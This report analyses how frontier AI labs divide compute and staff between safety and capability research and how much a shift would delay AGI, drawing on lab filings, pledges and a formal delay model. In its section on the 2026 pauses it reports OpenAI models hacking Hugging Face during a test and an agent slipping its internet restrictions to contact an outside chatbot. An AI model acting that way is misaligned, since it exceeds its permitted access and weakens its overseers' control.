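# Moving compute and staff between AI safety and capability research: does it change when AGI arrives?

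## What does it mean to move resources between safety and capability work?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A few companies, known in the field as labs, are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each lab does two kinds of research. Capability research makes models stronger through training runs, experiments and better algorithms. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing and evaluation.

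A lab can shift chips and people from capability research to safety research, or back again. Many people want more shifted to safety. Bengio and colleagues, for instance, called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such a shift may delay AGI by leaving fewer people and chips to develop it, but the effect also depends on what the safety research produces and what other labs do in the meantime.

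### Three uses for the same chips

"Compute" is the field's word for computing power: specialised chips and the hours they run. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, sorts a lab's compute into capability research, safety research and customer inference, which means running finished models for outside users who want questions answered or code written. If *x*, *s* and *i* are the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers, then

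*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Gan's baseline gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers, so an extra percentage point for safety has to come from one of the other two. These shares are modeling assumptions, and real labs can look quite different. Serving customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

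The equation matters mainly when labs have no spare chips, which is the situation Anthropic, at least, reports. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customers want more of it than it has. In that situation, any chip running a safety experiment is unavailable to other teams and customers.

Moving compute seldom means taking away chips that a team already has, because the total keeps growing. Gan assumes that total compute doubles every six months, so a lab with 1,000 chips would have 2,000 six months later. If the lab cut capability research's share from 50 to 40 percent over that time, its capability researchers would have 800 chips. That is 300 more than they started with, but 200 fewer than if their share had stayed at 50 percent.

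The effect on timing also depends on whether the compute comes from capability research or from serving customers. If a lab takes chips from customers, capability research keeps its share, and in Gan's model every new capability arrives on its original date while customers get less service. So when a lab announces that it will spend more compute on safety, we can't infer anything about timing without knowing where the compute comes from.

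Much the same is true of staff. A researcher who spends a month testing a model for deception is not spending it on the next training run, though people are harder to reassign than chips. The distinction between staff and chips is also blurring, because where models do part of the research, a lab can add research labour by running more copies of a model, which takes chips. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, which argues that fierce competition draws labour away from safety research, counts AI labour alongside human labour.

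### What exactly gets slower?

"Slowing AGI" can mean at least three things:

- A lab slows down when it reaches a given level of capability later than it otherwise would have.
- The frontier slows down when the best capability available at any lab rises less quickly. This is a statement about all labs taken together.
- The first AGI arrives later when the date on which any lab first builds AGI moves back.

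A lab can slow down without the first AGI arriving any later. Suppose Lab A is on course to build AGI in 27 months and Lab B in 24. Lab A moves a large part of its compute into safety research and slips to 33 months. It has lost half a year, and the first AGI still arrives in month 24, at Lab B. If the two had started in each other's places, with Lab A at 24 months and Lab B at 27, the same six-month slip would have moved the first AGI by three months and changed who built it. (Both versions assume that Lab B carries on exactly as before, which it might not.)

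Slowing the frontier for a year also might not delay the first AGI by a full year. If every lab held back its training runs for a year but kept buying chips, the labs would resume with a much larger stock of chips and might make up some of the lost time. People call this accumulated computing power a compute overhang. How much time it would make up is disputed.

Readers of the quantitative work can easily confuse one meaning with another. Gan models a single lab under a regulator. Rivals enter the model only through a rule that no capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because by then somebody else could overtake. The model covers the period from the Automated Coder, a milestone for AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts, which arrives 18 months later if nothing slows the lab down. A delay in this model is therefore a delay for one lab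 during that period. Estimating the effect on the date of the world's first AGI would require modeling the rivals as well.

### Three effects on the date

When a lab moves resources from capability research to safety research, the most direct effect is that it does less capability research. It runs fewer experiments and smaller training runs, so it reaches AGI later. How much its progress slows depends on how strongly progress responds to compute, and most models assume that a cut in compute slows progress by a smaller percentage than the cut itself.

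Capability spillover, which is capability progress that results from safety work, works against this by making AGI arrive sooner. *From AGI to ASI (2026)*, a report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes one way it could happen. A lab cannot make good use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system for automated research or deployment, so unsolved alignment problems may themselves hold capability back. If so, solving them would speed up capability progress. The report offers this as a possibility and does not measure it.

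Moving a chip from capability to safety research would bring a lab's AGI closer only if the spillover were so large that the chip contributed more to capability in the safety team than in the capability team. If it contributed a fifth as much, the lab would still lose four fifths of the chip's contribution to capability. The spillover could be large enough where a lab has badly neglected a safety problem that holds back its products. But a lab that noticed this would have a commercial reason to move the chip anyway, so such cases would probably not last long.

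When a leading lab slows down, its rivals' responses can bring AGI's arrival forward or delay it further. A rival that carries on unchanged limits how far the first AGI can slip, and one that sees an opening and spends more brings the date forward. But a rival that had been learning from the leader's methods now has less to learn from, which adds to the delay, as does a rival that slows down too. Labs seem to worry mostly about the responses that would limit or reverse the delay. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi interprets Anthropic's position to be that it will accept outside evaluators inside the company on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

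Moving resources from safety into capability reverses the first two effects. The lab gains capability research and loses whatever spillover the safety work was producing. Rivals could again respond in almost any way, including by speeding up because they now feel behind.

### The order of advances

Whether a later date would be good is a separate question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems it brings. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom emphasises the harm of waiting. He points out that some 170,000 people die every day, many of whom such an AI might have saved, and concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe, though perhaps with a brief pause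 before full deployment.

People on both sides of that disagreement can still care about which advances come first. This idea, called differential technological development, goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He assumed that probably nobody can prevent a technology that is feasible and lucrative, but that people can influence how fast various technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, vaccines should come before biological weapons. An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security.

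Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The forum introduction *Differential technological development* quotes his reply to the objection that cutting research is futile because somebody else will do it anyway. Even if every feasible technology is eventually built, he argued, it still matters "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context". He also noted that people almost never raise this objection to *increases* in funding, although the same reasoning would suggest that a country need not fund research that others will do regardless. When he restated the idea in a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he singled out technologies that raise existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

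For an AI lab, the idea distinguishes the order in which AGI and the methods to make it safe arrive from how quickly they arrive. Suppose AGI is four years away and the safety methods are five years away. Slowing everything down by a year puts AGI in year five and the methods in year six, so the methods still arrive a year after AGI. Getting the methods in three and a half years while AGI stays at four puts them first without delaying AGI. Moving compute from capability to safety research slows AGI somewhat and also speeds up the safety methods, so Gan describes the choice as a quantitative form of differential technological development.

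The order of advances can also change when nobody moves compute or staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation (2026)* suggests that as AI takes over more of the work of AI research, both safety and capability research could speed up. But safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, and capabilities would then advance faster than the safeguards they need. *Against racing to AGI* adds that when labs race, researchers get less time with the systems at each capability level before stronger ones replace them. On this view, slower progress at the frontier improves the order of advances even if safety research gets no extra compute.

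This leaves open whether AI itself should be sped up or slowed down. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it would help with other risks such as nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people today would agree, and he doubts more generally that technologies can be sorted this way in advance. For example, many analysts of Reagan's "Star Wars" programme thought its missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield looks defensive. Nielsen finds that well-informed people often say it is obvious how to classify a technology but give opposite answers.

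### Which work counts as safety work?

The same problem arises inside a lab, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the best-known case. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to get AI to do what people want when nobody can write the goal down as a formula. It also turned programs that only continued a text into assistants that customers would pay for. A lab that puts more chips into it could honestly count them as going to either safety or capability work.

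Interpretability research can be safety or capability work, depending on how people use the results. A tool that shows which internal features of a model are associated with deception could help a lab catch a dangerous system before release. The same tool might show an engineer why a model keeps failing at long calculations, and the engineer would presumably fix the problem.

Even evaluations, which look like the safest case because testing a model does not change it, give labs a score to aim for. *Safetywashing (2024)* found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a lab can train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as safety progress. Tests for dangerous capabilities avoid this problem, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that knowing a system is unsafe is of little use if nobody can stop its development or release.

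One way to distinguish safety work from capability work is by its effects, whatever its label. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research (2022)* proposes judging safety research by whether it improves safety relative to general capabilities. A method passes this test if it makes a model safer without changing its general abilities, but not if it raises both together, much like Bostrom's neutral technologies. Researchers can apply the test at least sometimes. For example, stronger image classifiers tend to be better at noticing inputs unlike anything in their training data, but researchers can also improve this skill without making the classifier more accurate.

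The test seems useful but incomplete. It needs a decent measure of safety, which is often missing. It also compares models at one moment, so it can miss some spillover that takes longer to appear. For example, a method could leave every capability score unchanged but make the product more trustworthy, which could bring in more customers and help pay for more chips.

Classifying the work is even harder for anyone outside the lab. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a workload is training or inference, but that telling safety research from capability research is more difficult. The share of resources a lab says it devotes to safety therefore depends a good deal on what the lab chose to call safety.

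## How do AI labs divide compute and staff, and what happened when they moved them?

Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives the most direct figure for safety's share of a lab's compute. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July.

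The 6 percent figure for safety depends on how Anthropic sorted the work. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company counted compute as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. If another 6 percent of research compute had gone to such dual-purpose work, Anthropic would still have reported 6 percent for safety, while a lab that counted that work as safety would have reported 12 percent for the same week. The figure is therefore probably low, as Anthropic itself says.

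The figure is also rough. Gan notes that it relies on best-effort labels, and one week is a short sample. If a lab moves chips from serving customers to a large training run, safety's share of research compute drops that week even though safety researchers have as many chips as before.

News reports disagree about what a second number in the post, 12 percent, measures. Soni takes it to be safety's share of the compute used in research that AI itself carries out, which would mean that this research leans more towards safety than Anthropic's research as a whole. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, seems to read it the same way, since she gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for safety depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes takes it to be the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research, which would have nothing to do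 with safety.

### Anthropic's accounts

Labs also use their chips for work other than research, so 6 percent of research compute is a smaller percentage of the total. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, helps show how much smaller. The 27 percent ceiling on paying customers' share of compute spending in the first half of 2026 comes from its accounts, which put the ceiling for 2025 at 38 percent.

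To get the 27 percent, one divides what Anthropic spent on serving paying customers by what it spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. Tom's Hardware set the relevant lines side by side and estimated the two that the filing doesn't give directly, free access and research:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
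| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free users, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the two periods. Roughly 70 percent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 20 percent to serving paying customers. This was a large shift towards research, even though spending on customers more than doubled.

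If about two thirds of Anthropic's compute goes to training, research and internal use, then 6 percent of that is about 4 percent of the company's total compute. The true figure may be a little lower, because some internal use isn't research. The 4 percent estimate is close to the 5 percent Gan assumes in his baseline. In dollars, 6 percent of $5.93 billion is about $350 million for half a year, if the week in July was typical.

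However, dollars are an imperfect measure of computing power. Anthropic buys most of its capacity well in advance and tops it up with short-term compute, which usually costs more per unit. If a lab ran research on 100 chips at $1 an hour and served customers on another 100 at $2 an hour, serving customers would account for two thirds of the spending but only half of the chips.

Service also doesn't have to get worse when its share of spending falls. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that newer models cost less to run for the same task. Both changes could let the company serve more customers with a smaller share of its chips.

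The accounts also don't separate safety from capability research. According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". An outside auditor would therefore need the company's internal labels as well as its accounts to check the 6 percent.

### OpenAI and the other labs

Before the filing appeared, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks trends in AI, had estimated Anthropic's spending using reporting by The Information. The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of about $9.7 billion. It also reported that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training. Gan cites Epoch's resulting estimate that about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development.

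The filing provides a partial check on Epoch's figure of 60 percent for research alone. If paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025, at least 62 percent went to everything else, including free users and internal use. That is compatible with Epoch's figure but can't confirm it exactly.

This makes Epoch's figures for OpenAI, whose filing for a stock market listing is confidential, slightly more credible. Gan cites Epoch's figures that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Both figures include safety research, but Gan cites no estimate of its share of the total.

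The compute OpenAI had available for research nearly tripled even as research's share fell from three quarters to a half, because the company's total compute grew so quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. Three quarters of the first number is 300,000, and half of the second is 850,000. Had research kept its old share, it would have had almost 1.3 million. This calculation is rough because the shares describe spending over whole years, while the chip counts describe the end of each year.

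Epoch derived the chip counts mainly from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which the company disclosed: 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Dividing OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute by plausible rental prices gave a similar answer. Epoch is less sure about the other labs. It estimates that at the end of 2025:

- Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than 1 million H100s.
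- xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000.
- Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's chips, which would be a little under 2 million.
- Meta's frontier lab probably had less than OpenAI, since Meta owned about 2.3 million in total and used many of them to choose what people see on Instagram and Facebook.

These totals cover all uses, and Epoch describes them as more tentative than its usual work. For xAI, DeepMind and Meta, they show how much compute could be moved, but not how much of it now goes to research or safety.

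### Papers and headcount

Another approach is to count what labs publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. A Google model used each title to estimate the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then classified each item as safety or not, and fitted a curve to see how safety's share had changed over time at each lab.

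Anthropic's share fell steadily, which surprised the author, given the company's reputation. OpenAI's rose, and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author thinks Anthropic may not have reduced its safety research, and that the people who build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may have started to publish more.

I put little weight on these trends as evidence of how the labs divide their resources. The method relies on titles, and it counts a short post the same as a paper that took twenty people a year. DeepMind's index also includes ordinary research papers, while the other two labs post only selected results on their websites.

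Labs also have reasons to publish safety results and keep capability results to themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic let an outside group report on the speed of its research but redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, explained that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If labs generally behave this way, a count of publications will overstate how much of their work is about safety.

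Counting staff would avoid some of these problems, but it would miss the growing share of research that models do. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with limited supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic rated its model Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, though none of that work was fully autonomous. According to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, but staff counts from 2024 and 2026 clearly aren't comparable.

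The agents also create a new problem in classifying compute as safety or capability. Anthropic screens every action they take before it happens. In August it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000. The screening makes the agents safer, but it also makes it possible to use them for capability research on this scale, so its compute could reasonably be counted as either.

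### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superintelligence alignment. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would give the team 20 percent of the compute it had already secured.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had at times struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month that the team's compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Fortune's sources were about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team, and their accounts fit what Leike wrote.

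Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the amount might have been modest. The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of that is 20,000, which would have been a little over 1 percent of the company's total by the end of 2025. The amount would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which the wording allows.

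Four percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 would equal at least 40,000 H100s. That is twice the narrow reading of OpenAI's pledge, although people are much more likely to describe 20 percent as a large commitment than 4 percent. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic's figure covers all its safety work and OpenAI's covered one team. Still, judging a percentage commitment requires knowing what total it applies to and whether that total grows with the lab.

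The phrase "over four years" is also ambiguous. OpenAI could have given the team an equal amount of compute each year or left most of it until the end. If most of it came in the fourth year, the team couldn't have used that compute to study the first year's models when they were new.

We can't learn from this episode how much a 20 percent shift would slow a lab down, because it seems no such shift took place. If the team didn't receive the chips, OpenAI presumably used them for something else, and any delay to its capability research would have been small. Proposals to make such shares compulsory would have to fix the vague baseline and add the missing check on delivery.

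### The pauses and transfers of 2026

In 2026, labs moved compute or staff mostly in reaction to incidents. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training afterwards.

The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In August OpenAI said it had stopped "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The term appears to mean training that prepares a model for release. The company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and started it again on 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

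Anthropic made a similar move. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises, such as a computer network it has to navigate. Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers off product work.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. It gave no end date, and it isn't clear whether the pause has ended.

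These are not necessarily moves from capability to safety, because a pause doesn't show what the chips were used for next. Labs often have to pay for chips even when they don't use them. Tom's Hardware lists several of Anthropic's contracts, including those with Google and Amazon, that require a minimum payment regardless of use. A lab with such contracts has a strong reason to put idle chips to some other use.

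During a pause in reinforcement learning, for example, OpenAI could have used the chips for safety tests, customers or other capability experiments, with quite different effects on when it reaches AGI. If the chips went to capability experiments, the pause would have changed the order of the work more than the amount. This is plausible because final training runs are only one part of capability research. One of the Epoch analyses that Gan cites is titled *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments*.

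Chips that one lab gives up can also end up at another. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second data centre. Epoch reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. xAI wasn't slowing down for safety, and it was building more capacity elsewhere. But the deal shows how readily a competitor will take up spare compute, so a lab that rented out its chips during a long pause might speed up a rival.

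Gan notes that Anthropic says it has delayed releasing some models, and limited who could use others at first, so that safety measures could keep pace. Delaying a release doesn't stop the company from using the model for its own research. It could even leave more compute for research, because fewer customers are using the new model.

Larger moves may depend on other labs. Anthropic says in its September post that it would expect its measurements, including the division of compute, to change if labs coordinated on pacing, which means deliberately controlling how soon they develop stronger AI.

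### Did the moves slow progress?

The public record shows no effect from the summer pauses. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, on 3 September. Models are usually compared using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Epoch later put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

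So progress stayed near its trend, but the index is too coarse to detect a two-week pause. At 14 points a year, two weeks are worth about half a point, and Epoch's uncertainty about a single model can be much larger. It gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of almost seven points (151.5 to 158.4), or about six months of progress. A lab could lose even two months without a visible effect on its next model's score.

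Astra would be a poor test even with a perfect index. OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused only six days before Astra's release, so that run probably contributed little to the released version. If the delay slowed OpenAI's progress, the effect should appear in a later model. But by then OpenAI will have more chips and perhaps better methods, and nobody will be able to observe the model it would have had without the pause.

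Anthropic is a second case, with better data. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, said the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic had given METR internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with its researchers. METR's work ran from August to October, according to Globaia, so it began in the month when Anthropic reported its pause. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

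METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out an effect from the pause. Globaia reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. If Anthropic would otherwise have made 24 months of progress in a year, measured at its old pace, stopping everything for one month would have reduced that to 22 months. The speedup would then have been about 1.8 instead of 2, which is well within METR's range. The real pause affected only some of the training, so it probably slowed progress less than that.

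METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI that helps with research, though with substantial uncertainty, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If this is right, a strong trend was speeding up Anthropic's research while the pause slowed part of it, so comparing its speed before and after August would mix the two effects. It might be better to ask researchers, before a pause starts, when they expect certain models to reach certain scores, and then compare those dates with what happens. An outside evaluator could plausibly do this, since METR already had access to some of Anthropic's estimates of how its models were progressing.

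OpenAI's shift between 2024 and 2025 was much larger than any of these pauses. Research and development fell from about three quarters of compute spending to about half, and the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at its faster pace. But research still had nearly three times as much compute as a year before, and the best score can come from any lab. OpenAI might have moved faster if research had kept its old share. The episode mainly shows that a lab can move a large share of its compute away from research and still make rapid progress if its total compute is growing fast enough.

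Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers is the clearest case of moving staff, but it probably had little direct effect on capability research, because the engineers came from product work. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the past year, which, given its total revenue, suggests a little over 5,000 employees. The 150 would then be only about 3 percent of its employees, though a larger percentage of its engineers.

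The transfer could still slow capability research indirectly. Product engineers help bring in the revenue that pays for chips, and some may work on tools that Anthropic's own researchers use. Claude Code, for example, is a product that Anthropic's researchers can also use to write their experiments. If the transfer slowed work on tools like that, capability research might lose some time, though safety researchers who use the same tools would lose some too.

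## How much does a lab slow down when it gives up research compute?

We can't tell from the public record how much a lab slows down when it gives up research compute, so estimates have to come from models. In Gan's model, a lab that halves capability research's share of its compute throughout an 18-month takeoff (the time from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates top human experts) finishes about four months late. If half the compute meant half the speed and nothing else changed, it would finish 18 months late. The delay is much shorter because halving the compute cuts the speed of progress by less than half, and because the lab's total compute keeps growing.

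### Why half the compute gives more than half the progress

When many teams run experiments at once, some test similar ideas or solve the same problem twice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this duplication in its model of AI research, so doubling research effort in the model less than doubles the rate of progress. By the same reasoning, a lab that halves its effort loses less than half its rate of progress, because it also removes some duplication.

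A lab that gives up compute can also choose which experiments to cut, and would presumably keep the ones it considers most promising. Its researchers still have their ideas, code and past results, though how far people can make up for missing chips is a separate question.

The research elasticity, ε, combines all of this in one number, the percentage change in the pace of capability progress for a 1 percent change in research compute. Halving compute would halve the pace if ε were 1 and leave it unchanged if ε were 0. Gan assumes that ε is 1/2, so a 1 percent cut in research compute slows progress by about half a percent.

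For larger cuts, the fraction of its pace that a lab keeps is the fraction of research compute it keeps, raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.5, a lab that keeps half of its research compute keeps 0.5^0.5, or 71 percent, of its pace. It would need four times as much research compute to double its pace.

Gan's equation for the pace of capability is:

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^ε

- *F* is capability, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that dominates top human experts.
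- *t* is time in months, so d*F*/d*t* is how much capability the lab gains per month.
- *x* is the research share, the fraction of the lab's compute that goes to capability research.
- *K* is the lab's total compute, so *xK* is its research compute.
- ε is the research elasticity.
- φ(*F*) is research productivity, meaning how much progress a given amount of research compute produces when the lab's best model has capability *F*.

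Research productivity rises with capability because stronger models are better at AI research. In Gan's baseline, it increases tenfold over the takeoff period. The companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same equation and describes the pace as research productivity times research capacity, where research capacity is (*xK*)^ε.

### From pace to arrival date

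The equation gives the pace at one moment. To find out when a lab finishes, one has to add up its progress over the whole period. Suppose that total compute doubles every *D* months and that the lab keeps the same research share throughout. The derivation then takes five steps:

1. Divide both sides of the equation by φ(*F*), which gives d*F*/φ(*F*) = (*xK*)^ε d*t*. The left side now depends only on capability and the right side only on time.
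2. Add up both sides from the start of the period to the end. The left side becomes the total research capacity needed to get from the Automated Coder to the endpoint. It is the same whatever share the lab chooses.
3. Work out the right side. Compute grows as 2^(*t*/*D*), so research capacity grows as 2^(ε*t*/*D*). By month *T*, the accumulated capacity is proportional to *x*^ε × [2^(ε*T*/*D*) − 1].
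4. Compare two versions of the lab. At full speed it has a research share of *x*₀ and finishes in month *T*₀. With the smaller share *x* it finishes in month *T*. Both versions need the same total capacity, so 2^(ε*T*/*D*) − 1 = (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × [2^(ε*T*₀/*D*) − 1].
5. Solve for the new date: *T* = (*D*/ε) × log₂{1 + (*x*₀/*x*)^ε × [2^(ε*T*₀/*D*) − 1]}.

In Gan's baseline, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the lab by 4.1 months. The full-speed lab finishes in 18 months, compute doubles every six months and ε is 1/2, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. The term for the full-speed lab is 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83. Halving the research share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59. Adding 1 gives 3.59, whose base-2 logarithm is 1.84, so the slowed lab finishes after 12 × 1.84, or 22.1, months.

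Without growth in compute, the lab would move at 71 percent of its old pace at every level of capability and take 1.41 times as long. It would finish in month 25.5, a delay of 7.5 months.

A small cut has a much smaller effect. If the research share falls from 50 to 45 percent, the multiplier is the square root of 50/45, or 1.054, and the lab finishes in month 18.6. That is a delay of 0.6 months, or about 18 days. The formula gives these results for three cuts from a 50 percent share:

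| New research share | Pace at the start, compared with full speed | Completion | Delay | Delay without compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 95% | Month 18.6 | 0.6 months | 1.0 month |
| 25% | 71% | Month 22.1 | 4.1 months | 7.5 months |
| 10% | 45% | Month 28.2 | 10.2 months | 22.2 months |

Research productivity, φ, doesn't appear in the final formula. It affects how long the takeoff period lasts at full speed, but once we fix that length at 18 months, the delay at the end is the same whether AI speeds up research tenfold or thirtyfold. This helps because the size of that speedup is one of the most disputed questions in AI forecasting.

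### How growing compute limits the delay

Growth in compute also limits the delay. Six months into the takeoff period, a lab with a 25 percent research share has as many research chips as a lab with a 50 percent share had at the start, and its research compute stays six months behind from then on. Even if it had done no research in those six months, it could then follow the 50 percent lab's path six months late. Because it did some research, its delay must be shorter than six months.

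*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a lab that starts a year late. The lab's compute has quadrupled by then, so it can reproduce the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

The extra compute also makes the slowdown shrink over time. At the start of the period, the lab with the halved share progresses 29 percent more slowly than it would at full speed. When it reaches the endpoint, it is progressing only about 10 percent more slowly than the full-speed lab was at the same capability, because it gets there later and has more chips by then.

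As a result, most of the delay comes early. Gan's lab reaches the halfway point in capability in month 15.1 at full speed and in month 18.8 with the halved share. So 3.7 of the 4.1 months of delay come in the first half, and the second half takes only about 11 days longer than at full speed.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI development, describes this as a weakness of constant compute shares. The group, which forecasts AI progress, would rather gain the extra time late in takeoff, when it thinks the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

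### What changes the answer

Moving one percentage point of compute out of research delays completion by 0.11 months in Gan's baseline, or a little over three days. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects that delay and the delay from halving the research share. Gan reports the one-point delays for the baseline, the elasticity of 0.3, the 65 percent share and the other two takeoff lengths. The remaining figures follow from his formula.

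| Assumption changed | Delay from moving one point | Delay from halving the research share |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 months | 4.1 months |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.08 months | 2.9 months |
| ε = 1 | 0.15 months | 5.4 months |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 0.09 months | 4.1 months |
| Research starts with 35% of compute | 0.16 months | 4.1 months |
| Takeoff period of 9 months | 0.07 months | 2.7 months |
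| Takeoff period of 36 months | 0.15 months | 5.4 months |
| Compute doubles every 9 months | 0.13 months | 4.9 months |

The formula depends only on the ratio of a lab's old share to its new one. Halving the share has the same effect whatever the starting share, but losing a single percentage point matters more when the share is small, because the point is a larger fraction of it. Estimating a delay therefore requires knowing what fraction of its research compute a lab gave up. Moving five percentage points to safety could mean giving up a tenth of capability research at one lab and a fifth at another.

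The elasticity (ε) matters less when compute is growing. Without growth, halving the research share would cause a delay of 4.2 months if ε were 0.3 and 18 months if it were 1. With growth, the range narrows to between 2.9 and 5.4 months, because a higher elasticity makes the cut more harmful but also makes the lab benefit more from each new batch of chips.

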